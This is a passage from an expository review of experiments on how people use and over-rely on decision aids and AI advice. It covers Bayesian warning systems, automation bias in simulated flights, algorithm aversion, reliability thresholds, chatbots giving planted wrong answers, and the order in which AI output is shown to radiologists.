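The first experiment ran for 30 sessions, and people improved with experience. On average, they put about as much probability on the correct hypothesis as the computer did, with no significant difference overall. But the computer's first choice was the correct hypothesis significantly more often. These results may seem contradictory, but an invented example with four hypotheses shows how both can be true:

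| | Probability given to the correct hypothesis in four cases | Average | Correct hypothesis ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 40%, 40%, 40%, 40% | 40% | 4 of 4 |
| Person | 70%, 70%, 10%, 10% | 40% | 2 of 4 |

The computer always gives one hypothesis 40% and the other three 20% each. The person always gives a favourite 70% and the others 10% each, but the favourite is correct only half the time. The person is wrong more often than the computer, but overconfidence makes up for this.

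The average probability on the correct hypothesis is a poor measure of diagnosis because people can raise it by exaggerating their confidence. If this person had honestly put 50% on each favourite and divided the rest equally, the average would have been only 33%. Claiming complete certainty every time would have raised it to 50%, well above the computer's. Exaggeration doesn't affect the number of correct first choices, so the computer's advantage on that measure is more convincing.

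People in both experiments stated higher probabilities than the data justified, particularly in the second, in which Schum and colleagues varied the fidelity of the incoming information. The researchers had predicted that people would fall further behind the computer as fidelity declined, but the results only partly supported this.

The prediction was reasonable, because unreliable reporting weakens evidence more than one might expect. Suppose an army moves troops to the border in 50% of the months before an attack and in 5% of quiet months. If troops have certainly moved, the likelihood ratio is 10, which raises the probability of an attack from 50% to 91%. Now suppose the only evidence is a report that is right 80% of the time, whether or not troops have moved. A report of movement will occur in 50% of months before an attack (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) and in 23% of quiet months (0.05 × 0.8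 + 0.95 × 0.2). Its likelihood ratio is only about 2.2, which raises the probability from 50% to 68%. A person who treats the report as certain will be much too confident, putting the probability at 91%.

Edwards had found the opposite error, conservatism, in his experiments with bags of chips, and he found it again in a study in which 64 people followed evidence about an enemy on a map. People are evidently too cautious in some situations and too confident in others, so a machine that made everyone's odds more extreme would have improved calibration in Edwards's study and worsened it in the Ohio State experiments. Using a machine to combine people's judgements of individual reports doesn't require assuming that they always err in the same direction, but it does require those judgements to be sound.

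Schum and colleagues thought their results tended to support such a machine. Their experiments compared people's estimates with a computer's, which is a good way to test whether the computer should take over the combining. They didn't measure how accurate a commander would be after seeing the computer's answer, and the earlier experiment with the eight-man team gives little reason to assume that the commander would be as accurate as the computer.

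### People judge the reports and the computer multiplies

In Edwards's own system, PIP ("probabilistic information processing"), a computer multiplies people's likelihood ratios. In his main experiment, set in the fictional warning centre at the Pentagon, Edwards compared PIP with three systems in which people combined the reports in their heads. When PIP produced odds of 99 to 1 (a probability of 99%), the next best system produced odds of only 4.5 to 1 (82%) from the same evidence.

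Edwards used "efficiency" to mean how much certainty a system extracted from the same reports. He concluded that PIP was at least twice as efficient as the next best system. His abstract and introduction differ on whether it was four or five times as efficient as a system typical of those then in use.

If PIP's odds were correct, the difference could greatly delay a warning. Suppose the probability of an attack starts at 1%, and independent reports arrive that are each three times as likely before an attack as in peacetime. A centre that waits until the probability reaches 50% will need 5 reports if it combines them correctly. On a logarithmic scale, odds of 4.5 to 1 are about a third as far from even as odds of 99 to 1, and people who moved only a third as far with each report would need 13 reports. The delay would be much shorter in a centre that raised the alert at 2%, which would need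 one report if people updated correctly and two if they moved only a third as far.

Nobody could tell whether PIP's odds were correct. Edwards acknowledged that he had no objective model of how the data arose, so he could not compare PIP with the best possible performance. The experiment shows that PIP was more responsive to the evidence, but a more responsive system can be less accurate, particularly if its users tend to overrate individual reports. For example, ten independent reports with a true likelihood ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 58. If people judge each ratio to be 2, the computer will calculate a combined ratio of 1,024.

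The starting probabilities can also be wrong. Schum and colleagues describe Edwards's view that one can choose them more or less arbitrarily, as long as they are not too close to 0 or 1, because the incoming data will outweigh them. This works only if the data are strong enough. If all the reports together have a likelihood ratio of 50, someone who starts from even odds will end at 98%, while someone who starts from a base rate of 2% will end at about 50%. Attacks are rare, so a warning centre may well face this problem.

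In a smaller experiment, Edwards could calculate the right answer. The evidence consisted of bigrams, or pairs of letters, and the task was still hard for people. PIP did far better than a system in which people stated the final odds themselves. PIP's odds were roughly comparable to the optimal ones, sometimes more extreme and sometimes less.

This is much better evidence for PIP than the large study. It suggests that people can judge individual items reasonably well and go wrong mostly in combining them, which is the misaggregation account. Intelligence reports are harder, though, because they may not be independent and an enemy may have planted some of them.

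Edwards also compared people who could see the system's accumulated odds while judging reports with people who could not. Theory suggested that showing the odds might be a bad idea, and his data supported this. Suppose the odds of war stand at 20 to 1, and an ambiguous report arrives that is equally likely in war and peace. Someone who sees the odds may rate the report as twice as likely in war as in peace. The computer will then raise the odds to 40 to 1, even though the report provided no evidence either way. Hiding the odds keeps the display from causing this error.

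In PIP, the computer's odds are the diagnosis, and Edwards's comparisons measure how good that diagnosis is. In a real warning centre, an officer would read the odds and form an opinion. An officer who found odds of 99 to 1 hard to believe might report something closer to 4.5 to 1, which would remove most of PIP's advantage.

### Intelligence analysts who could change the output

Adelman, Donnell and colleagues (1981), in *Improving Tactical Intelligence Analysis*, tested an aid of this kind for the US Army, in which the analyst made the final judgement. They note that earlier studies of PIP had used college students and relatively simple tasks. Their participants were 12 experienced tactical intelligence analysts and 18 Army officers who had just finished their intelligence training. Some in each group used the aid and others worked without it.

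The analysts all worked through the same shortened version of an exercise from the Army's Command and General Staff College. An opposing force could attack US troops along any of four routes. The analysts read a description of the forces, terrain and weather, and estimated how likely an attack was along each route. They then received ten messages covering two days of enemy activity, which generally pointed to the second and third routes, and estimated the likelihoods again.

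Before the study, the researchers learned from discussions and trial runs that analysts would never use an aid if they couldn't revise its probabilities. They therefore let analysts make changes at every stage. An analyst first ranked the four routes by likelihood and said how many times as likely the top route was as each of the others. The aid turned these odds into probabilities that summed to 1. If the analyst changed a probability, the aid showed the odds it implied, which the analyst could also change. After the messages, the aid combined the analyst's likelihood ratios using Bayes's theorem, and the analyst could again accept or change the result.

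Analysts without the aid also wrote down their starting odds, likelihood ratios and final odds. Otherwise, any improvement among the aided analysts might have come from judging the messages one by one rather than from the computer's arithmetic.

With the aid, both experienced and newly trained analysts distinguished significantly better between the most and least likely routes and were significantly less conservative. This appears to be a better result than the one at Ohio State, because the aid changed the answers of professionals who could overrule it.

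But "most likely" meant most likely according to the majority of the analysts. As Adelman and colleagues expected, the aided analysts put more probability on the routes that the majority favoured. This would be an improvement only if the majority was right. If the enemy had staged the activity on the second and third routes to hide an attack along the fourth, the aid would have made the analysts' judgements worse.

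The test of conservatism has a different weakness. The researchers compared each analyst's final probabilities with those that Bayes's theorem gave for the analyst's own starting odds and likelihood ratios. Aided analysts could see the calculated probabilities on the screen and would match them exactly if they accepted them unchanged. The smaller gap therefore shows that many analysts were willing to accept the calculation, but it doesn't show that their likelihood ratios were accurate.

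Not all the analysts accepted the aid's output. Adelman and colleagues report that some analysts' final probabilities followed the theorem, others were slightly or extremely conservative, and some went further than the theorem would allow. An aid can improve average performance while having little effect on some users. One would need to know which route the enemy was going to take to judge whether the analysts were right to change the output.

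Even knowing the correct answer would not have helped much, because there was only one exercise, and thirty analysts judging the same attack provide thirty opinions about a single case. The researchers could measure how much the analysts agreed and how far the messages moved them, but not how often they would detect a real attack or raise a false alarm.

Adelman and colleagues took into account that analysts seldom report probabilities to a commander. Analysts usually rank the enemy's possible courses of action and explain the ranking, so the aid could have changed their probabilities without changing anything the commander would see. In this exercise the aid did affect the rankings, making them more consistent with the messages, judging by the likelihood ratios that both groups had given. A commander would probably welcome this consistency, but it would be a disadvantage if the enemy had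 written the messages.

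## Experiments on following and ignoring imperfect machine advice

Most of the experiments on threat indicators used a machine that calculated correctly, and tested how much people used the result. In real use, aids also make mistakes. An aid may miss a real threat or report one that doesn't exist, and its user then has to notice the error. To measure how often people notice, psychologists have built aids that fail at planned moments.

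Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people working with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a desktop computer. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always correct.

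Over the eight flights, the aid gave a correct prompt for 88 of the 100 events, no prompt for 6 and a wrong prompt for 6. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce (omission errors), while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Students followed the wrong prompts 65% of the time (commission errors). Nine of 39 students followed all six wrong prompts, and only one followed none. Students could have seen that each prompt was wrong by glancing at the gauges or the map, so this is good evidence of automation bias and not just of sensible trust in a good machine.

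According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, students without the aid outperformed those who had it. That is true of the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better:

| Average number of events handled correctly | Without the aid | With the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt | 71.85 | 83.03 | +11.18 |
| 6 events with no prompt | 5.82 | 3.56 | −2.26 |
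| 6 events with a wrong prompt | 6.00 | 2.08 | −3.92 |
| All 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 | +4.99 |

Skitka gives the totals, the scores on the 88 events and the numbers of errors, and the other figures follow by subtraction. (Students without the aid had no wrong prompts to follow, so they get full marks for those six events.)

The aid helped overall because it failed on only one event in eight. A correct prompt raised a student's chance of responding correctly by about 13 percentage points, while a failure of the aid lowered it by about 51 points. With effects of that size, the benefit would have disappeared if the aid had failed on one event in five. Students would probably have trusted such an aid less, so the actual break-even point could differ. This aid would seem harmful if an experimenter examined only the failures, but the overall result alone would not show that it created new kinds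 of error.

### Why people follow a wrong prompt

A student who follows a wrong prompt may not have looked at the gauge, or may have seen that the two conflicted and believed the aid. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that showed readers the information from both sources.

In one experiment, 70 students imagined flying a damaged aircraft with two engines. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story that varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable. The averages were also close to zero in stories about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor.

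Skitka concludes that the students in the flight task had probably failed to check the gauges. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because readers of a scenario have no joystick to attend to and know the exact reliability of each source, which people in real control rooms rarely do. Some students also had strong preferences that the average does not show. In the aircraft story, the scores fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges.

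In the car and reactor stories, students showed a different bias. One source called for action, such as shutting down the reactor, while the other implied that nothing was wrong, and students tended to follow whichever source called for action. In the reactor story, the average was +0.36 when the computer called for a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, so students favoured shutting down the reactor but showed hardly any preference for the computer itself. In signal detection theory, this is a low criterion. Most warning aids call for action, so some apparent automation bias may just be a readiness to act.

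Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain omission and commission errors mainly by attention. When an aid is nearly always right, checking it rarely turns up a mistake. In the flight task, a student who verified every prompt would have found one only about once in 16 checks. Someone with other work to do will therefore check less often, which does no harm while the aid works. But when the aid misses an event, the user isn't watching the gauge, and when it gives a wrong prompt, obeying it is quicker than reading and interpreting the gauges. Parasuraman and Manzey add that people may look at the right instrument without taking in what it shows, so a record of where they looked doesn't prove that they checked.

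One result from the flight task fits this account less well. Students with the aid did not track the target significantly better than the other students, although they should have if the aid had freed their attention for the joystick. They also found the task just as hard. They apparently checked less without putting the saved effort to visible use elsewhere.

The students may also have felt that checking was no longer their job. Those who said that the aid let them offload responsibility missed more unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong prompts (0.66). However, they answered these questions after the flights, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than why.

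### A second person, training and reminders

A second person might catch what the first misses, but if people check less because they share responsibility with a machine, sharing it with another person might make them check even less. Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 48 pairs fly together, all with a fallible aid. On average, the participants missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people watched the gauges independently and each missed 31% of these events, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs did not do significantly better than the students who flew alone.

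The second student also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which simulated a co-pilot's other duties, so a crew member with no other duties might have helped more. Still, the experiment was large enough that a drop from 31% to 10% would probably have shown up, so two officers who watch the same screen should not count as two independent checks.

Skitka also tried some simple remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt made no difference. Students followed 3.84 of the six wrong prompts after ordinary training, 3.31 after being told they must verify every prompt, and 2.59 after training that also explained omission and commission errors. Only the last group did significantly better, and they still followed 43% of the wrong prompts. None of the remedies reduced omission errors.

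This pattern makes sense if the main problem is that people don't look. A wrong prompt gives them an occasion to remember their training. When a prompt is missing, they can catch the problem only if they keep watching the gauges while nothing appears to be happening, and a lesson before the flight does little to help them do that.

### Professional pilots

Professionals might check more carefully than students, who have little at stake in a simulated flight. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline-type "glass-cockpit" pilots, who fly with computer displays instead of traditional dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes such trials, in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five indicators of an engine fire besides the crew-alerting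 system. During the flight, that system falsely announced an engine fire.

Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. This contradicted their answers on a questionnaire, where they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So by their own account, shutting it down was not a sensible precaution against a possible fire, even though a real fire could be disastrous.

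Some pilots seem to have believed that they had followed it. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recalls that pilots "remembered" several indicators that confirmed the fire and used them to justify the shutdown, though none of those indicators had been present. The alert may have led pilots to misread the instruments at the time, or they may have filled in the missing evidence later, when explaining their decision. Either way, a person's own account is weak evidence that they checked an aid before accepting its diagnosis.

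In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this association only after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The experiment therefore gives an organisation little reason to expect that announcing a review will make its staff check more.

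Mosier describes a later study in which pilots who saw contradictory indicators took longer to diagnose the problem, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Conflicting instruments can therefore prompt pilots to look for more information, if they notice the conflict and have time to investigate it.

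None of this evidence gives an error rate for professionals that is comparable to the students' 65%. Virtually all the pilots obeyed the false fire alarm, but that was a single dramatic event, and every pilot had the aid, so there was no unaided group for comparison. A false fire alarm may also be harder to ignore than a wrong prompt about a gauge. In another experiment that Aviation Today mentions, 75% of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists, which suggests that the automation changed what crews did.

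### A list of distances or a recommended target

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied the same question in a military setting with 18 participants. The task was a simplified "sensor-to-shooter" problem, in which an operator uses sensor data to match weapons to targets. Participants looked at a map of enemy and friendly units, identified the most dangerous enemy and chose the friendly unit to engage it.

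An information aid listed the possible pairings with the relevant distances and left the comparison to the person. Three decision aids ranked the pairings and differed in how many they showed, from the full ranking to only the best choice. The aids were right on either 80% or 60% of trials.

People decided faster with an aid that was right. When the more reliable aids were wrong, the decision aids reduced accuracy more than the information aid did. Both types of less reliable aid reduced accuracy when they were wrong.

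The attention account explains this fairly well. Someone with a list of distances still has to compare the units, and may notice along the way that a figure doesn't match the map. Someone with a recommended pairing can skip the comparison, and an aid that is right 80% of the time somewhat encourages this. But the account leaves out that the two kinds of failure are not equally serious, since a wrong recommendation gives a complete wrong answer while a wrong distance may not change the best pairing. The task also combined judging which enemy was most dangerous with choosing how to respond, so it is not a pure test of diagnosis.

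### When people give a machine too little weight

The students in Skitka's flight task followed most of the aid's wrong prompts, even though they underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure for both was 94%. Judging by these estimates alone, the students seemed to trust the aid too little.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who doubt a machine may reject it outright when they can. In some of the experiments, participants used application data to predict how well MBA students would do, and a statistical model made forecasts for the same students. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. They forgave human mistakes more readily than the model's, and those who had seen the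 model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, so aversion isn't a general dislike of machines. Their participants mostly hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, which may explain much of the difference from the studies that found aversion.

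In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This supports what Army intelligence analysts had told researchers who tested an aid on them, that they would not use a machine whose probabilities they couldn't revise.

The same person can wrongly reject a machine's advice at one time and wrongly follow it at another. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between a model and a human judge, and rejecting the model took no more effort than accepting it. In the flight task, students had to read a gauge while steering before they could reject a prompt, so following it was easier. An analyst might refuse to adopt a new warning model after one notorious false alarm, then stop reading the reports behind its output once it is in use. If an organisation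 tries to overcome the initial refusal by building trust in the model, it could make the later over-reliance worse.

People also underuse good advice when they have no other task to do. Bartlett and McCarley asked participants to judge whether a patch of dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The participants came closest to the two least efficient ways of using an aid. Someone who is right 75% of the time alone and tosses a coin whenever they disagree with this aid would be right 84% of the time, still 9 points below the aid.

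These participants had both the dots and the aid's opinion in front of them, but they still couldn't tell well enough which to believe. Showing them how sure the aid was, instead of a plain "blue" or "orange", made little difference. Busy people might instead miss the aid's mistakes because they aren't looking.

### How reliable an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, looked for the reliability at which an aid stops being useful. They took 35 comparisons from 20 studies and plotted the benefit of each aid against its reliability. The benefit fell to zero at about 70% reliability, and below that, people with the aid generally did worse than people without one.

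The effect of reliability was stronger when people had a heavy workload. Wickens and Dixon suggest that busy people depend on a poor aid to save their attention for other tasks, even when doing so makes them less accurate. This is awkward for designers, since a heavy workload is a common reason for installing an aid.

Many designers now treat 70% accuracy as a rule of thumb, but no single figure can apply to every task, because an aid's benefit also depends on how accurate people are without it. Skitka's students got 82% of the ordinary events right without help, and the rates in the flight task put the break-even point at about 80%. An accuracy of 70% also means little when threats are rare, since an aid that never raised an alarm would easily exceed it. Misses and false alarms would need separate thresholds, which would depend on the base rate and on people's unaided accuracy.

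The type of help matters as well as its reliability. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, a measure combining stage and level. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the machine functioned. They performed worse when it failed, and they had a poorer grasp of the situation. The harm was greatest once the machine selected the action rather than only analysing information. Rovira and colleagues had found the same thing with their more reliable aids.

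Most of these results come from simplified tasks, and the trade-off may not carry over to complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning tested for it among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Professional crews share much knowledge about their plant and have many instruments to consult, which may keep them from losing track of the situation when one system does more of the work. However, the experiments had few crews and could have missed a moderate effect.

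Neither meta-analysis compared the aided person with the machine working alone, but the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues did. In that analysis, people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The exception was when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, in which case the combination tended to beat both. When the AI was more accurate, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

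People who know a task well can probably recognise some of a weaker machine's mistakes and still use its advice to catch a few cases they would have missed. When people are worse at the task than the machine, they are less able to judge which is right in a disagreement, but they also gain the most from its help compared with working alone.

### Chatbots with planned mistakes

The older aids gave a short prompt or a number, whereas a chatbot gives an answer with an explanation, and people use it for reasoning itself. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on what people do when the explanation is persuasive but the answer is wrong.

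Participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen might cost $11 together, with the notebook costing $10 more than the pen. Most people first think the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short justification. Because the experimenters controlled the answers, it doesn't matter much that newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o.

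The first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without access got 45.8% of the questions right, while those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot's answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of a machine's answer with hardly any scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates how often this happened, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one people are most likely to think of themselves, and some of those who "followed" it would have given the same answer anyway. The change in accuracy is a better measure. If correct answers never misled anyone and wrong ones never helped, the chatbot's correct answers corrected about 46% of the responses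 that would otherwise have been wrong, and its wrong answers led to errors in about 31% of those that would otherwise have been right. These figures cover all the questions, including those on which people did not consult the chatbot.

Averaged over its correct and wrong answers, the chatbot did not make people less accurate:

| Conditions | Questions right without the chatbot | Questions right with it available | Change in percentage points |
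|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | about 51.3% | +5.5 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | +5.0 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 38.9% | +6.3 |
| Experiment 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | +7.2 |
| Experiment 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | −0.9 |

The 51.3% figure assumes that the chatbot gave equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. In the second and third experiments, each person answered only one question without the chatbot, so the changes are uncertain by several points. Even so, an aid that was wrong about half the time seems to have helped slightly in four of the five rows. Its accuracy was far below the 70% that Wickens and Dixon found, but the people it seems to have helped were right less than half the time alone. There was no such benefit among people who were right 64% of the time alone.

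### Time limits, bonuses and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit made participants much less accurate when they worked alone, but they consulted the chatbot about as often as people without a limit. There was also no reliable evidence that the limit made them worse at telling the chatbot's correct answers from its wrong ones.

Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the 30-second limit lowered accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot's answers were correct, and from 20% to 12% when they were wrong. Even with the limit, people given correct answers did far better than people with unlimited time and no chatbot. But the people who used the chatbot at least twice had chosen to do so, and may have differed from the others in ability or confidence. Shaw and Nave also counted unanswered questions as wrong, and typing a question to the chatbot uses up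 some of the 30 seconds, so part of the drop may have come from people running out of time.

The third experiment had 450 online participants. Half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other half rejected 20%. The first group also followed slightly more of the chatbot's correct answers.

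Much of this apparently large improvement in resisting bad advice may have come from better reasoning. People with the bonus and feedback were also much better at solving puzzles alone, and someone who has worked out the right answer has a reason to reject a wrong one. By the same calculation as before, the chatbot's wrong answers spoiled about 28% of otherwise correct responses among people without the bonus and feedback, and about 29% among people with them. These estimates are too rough to rule out a modest improvement, but they don't suggest a large one. Shaw and Nave likewise found no significant change in how strongly the chatbot's correctness affected people's accuracy. They gave the bonus and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

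Nobody told the participants that the chatbot would fail on half the questions, and anyone used to getting good answers from such a system had some reason to trust this one. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible. Participants who got feedback had better grounds for doubt and still followed 58% of the wrong answers. However, they saw only six questions with the chatbot available, so they had little chance to learn how often it failed.

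The machine's advice was also unusually easy to check, because everything needed to solve a puzzle was on the screen and a little algebra would have given the answer. An intelligence analyst who doubts a machine's reading of troop movements may have no comparable way to prove it wrong. But the analyst has a stronger reason to take that reading into account, since neither it nor the analyst's own judgement is certain to be right.

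The chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, people without it rated their confidence at 65% on average and got 46% of the questions right. Those with access to it rated their confidence at 77% and got about 51% right. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 20 points to about 26. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked people how confident they were on each question, they were more often right when they felt surer. But they were about as confident when the chatbot had given a wrong answer as when it had given a correct one.

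## Experiments on when the machine speaks and what it shows

A machine with the same error rate can help one user and mislead another, depending on how it presents its output. Designers have to decide whether to show the output before or after users form their own opinion, and whether it should contain a description of the problem, a recommended response, a level of confidence or an explanation.

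Order matters because of anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from an initial number or opinion when given new evidence. Suppose a radiologist reading a scan alone would put the chance of a tumour at 20%, the AI puts it at 80%, and a sensible compromise would be 50%. A radiologist who sees the AI's figure first and adjusts too little might settle on 65%, while one who makes their own estimate first might settle on 35%, even though both have the same evidence.

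A first judgement made without the machine also keeps the person's errors independent of the machine's, which in theory makes the two more accurate together. Someone who has already seen the machine's marker on a blurred patch may interpret the patch as the marker suggests. But this independence helps only if the person then combines the two judgements instead of always keeping the first answer.

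### Radiologists who answered first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight had to record a provisional diagnosis first, which they could revise after seeing the output. The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding, and a red triangle marked those at 60% or above. A finding counted as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the image earlier had reported it.

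The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and switched in only about 5% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed. Their final answers were therefore very close to what they would have given without the AI. They were right 90% of the time, compared with 91% for the radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start and 94% for the AI alone.

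Seeing the AI's output at once did influence what radiologists reported near the 60% confidence cut-off. Among those who saw it at once, 20% reported findings the AI scored just below the cut-off, and 48% reported those just above it. Among those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. This second group had seen no triangles when they made nearly all of their diagnoses, so their 15-point rise probably reflects the X-rays themselves, or chance. The first group's rise was 13 points larger, which looks like the effect of a red triangle.

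The pull was weaker where a mistake would matter most. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, 67% of the radiologists who saw the flag at once reported it, against 65% of those who answered first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. (The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results.)

For the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, and where the "correct" answer is therefore most trustworthy, Fogliato and colleagues also separated the AI's right and wrong outputs:

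| Radiologists' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI's output shown at once | 96% | 62% |
| AI's output shown after a provisional diagnosis | 94% | 66% |

Taken at face value, showing the output at once gains 2 points when the AI is right and loses 4 when it is wrong. It would then help overall whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, which this AI easily was. I would not rely on the exact figure, because differences this small are well within the noise for 19 people, and the researchers say their experiment was too small to detect them.

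Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, even though one group answered before seeing the AI's output. This may be because the radiologists who answered first often spent little time on the output afterwards. They also rated it helpful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group.

A less obvious drawback of having radiologists answer before they see the AI's output is that they may seek fewer second opinions. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had answered first wanted to consult a colleague 9% of the time, compared with 22% for those who had seen its output from the start. Committing to an answer seems to have made them treat the disagreement as less of a warning. These rates are uncertain, though, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

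### Making people think before they see the answer

If people stick to an answer once they have recorded it, a designer could get them to think about the problem without having them record an answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of doing this with 199 online participants. They looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

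In the plain designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The other designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, required people to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they could see the suggestion.

| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that forced thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
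| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

(Buçinca and colleagues report the figures for all meals and for those where the AI was wrong. The row for a correct AI follows from its 75% accuracy.)

People who could find the right ingredient about half the time on their own almost never found it when the AI suggested the wrong one. Designs that forced people to think reversed a little under half of this loss, raising accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong, but they lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, these effects nearly cancelled out. By the same arithmetic, forcing people to think would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about four times in five, though a small error in the estimated 5-point loss would change that threshold considerably.

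The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer making people record a first answer over using a delay or a button. Recording a first answer can still help by making people work through the evidence, as the activity estimates did in the 1985 experiment on threat indicators.

People handled wrong suggestions best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an organisation that asked its staff which interface they preferred could easily end up with the one that protects them least from the AI's errors. The benefit was uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking completed the whole task correctly 11% of the time with the forcing designs, up from 2% with the plain ones. For people who enjoy it less, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

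### How far the effect of order generalises

Earlier experiments with lay people had mixed results. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Green and Chen found that people made slightly better predictions when they answered before seeing the machine's advice, while an experiment Fogliato ran with other colleagues found no difference.

Experts don't always stick to a first answer as the veterinary radiologists did. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, experts made one estimate alone and then another with the AI's advice. In a model of their final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had a weight of 0.41. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. Adjusting a number is easier than reversing a yes or a no, which may explain why these experts changed their answers so much more than the radiologists did. Whether they should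 have done so depends on how accurate the AI was compared with them, which the weights don't measure.

Advice shown after people give their own answer may come too late to help. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for medical emergencies, with questions such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion. The system had a correct recommendation for 306 answers, but in 103 of these cases participants answered and moved on before it appeared. In only 15 cases did they switch from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing it. Where the recommendation was incorrect, they switched to a wrong answer in 2 of 102 cases. This is a low rate of harm, but people who move on before a recommendation appears cannot benefit from it either.

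The order of information affects opinions even when there is no right or wrong answer. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews swayed consumers more when they appeared before the reviews than after them, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. A summary at the top of a page can therefore shape a reader's initial opinion, and the same may apply when a machine summarises reports for an analyst.

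### Describing the problem or recommending a response

Engineers distinguish between a status display, which describes the situation, and a command display, which shows the user what to do. *Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) compared the two in an aircraft-identification task. Wrong output harmed performance least among participants who saw only status information.

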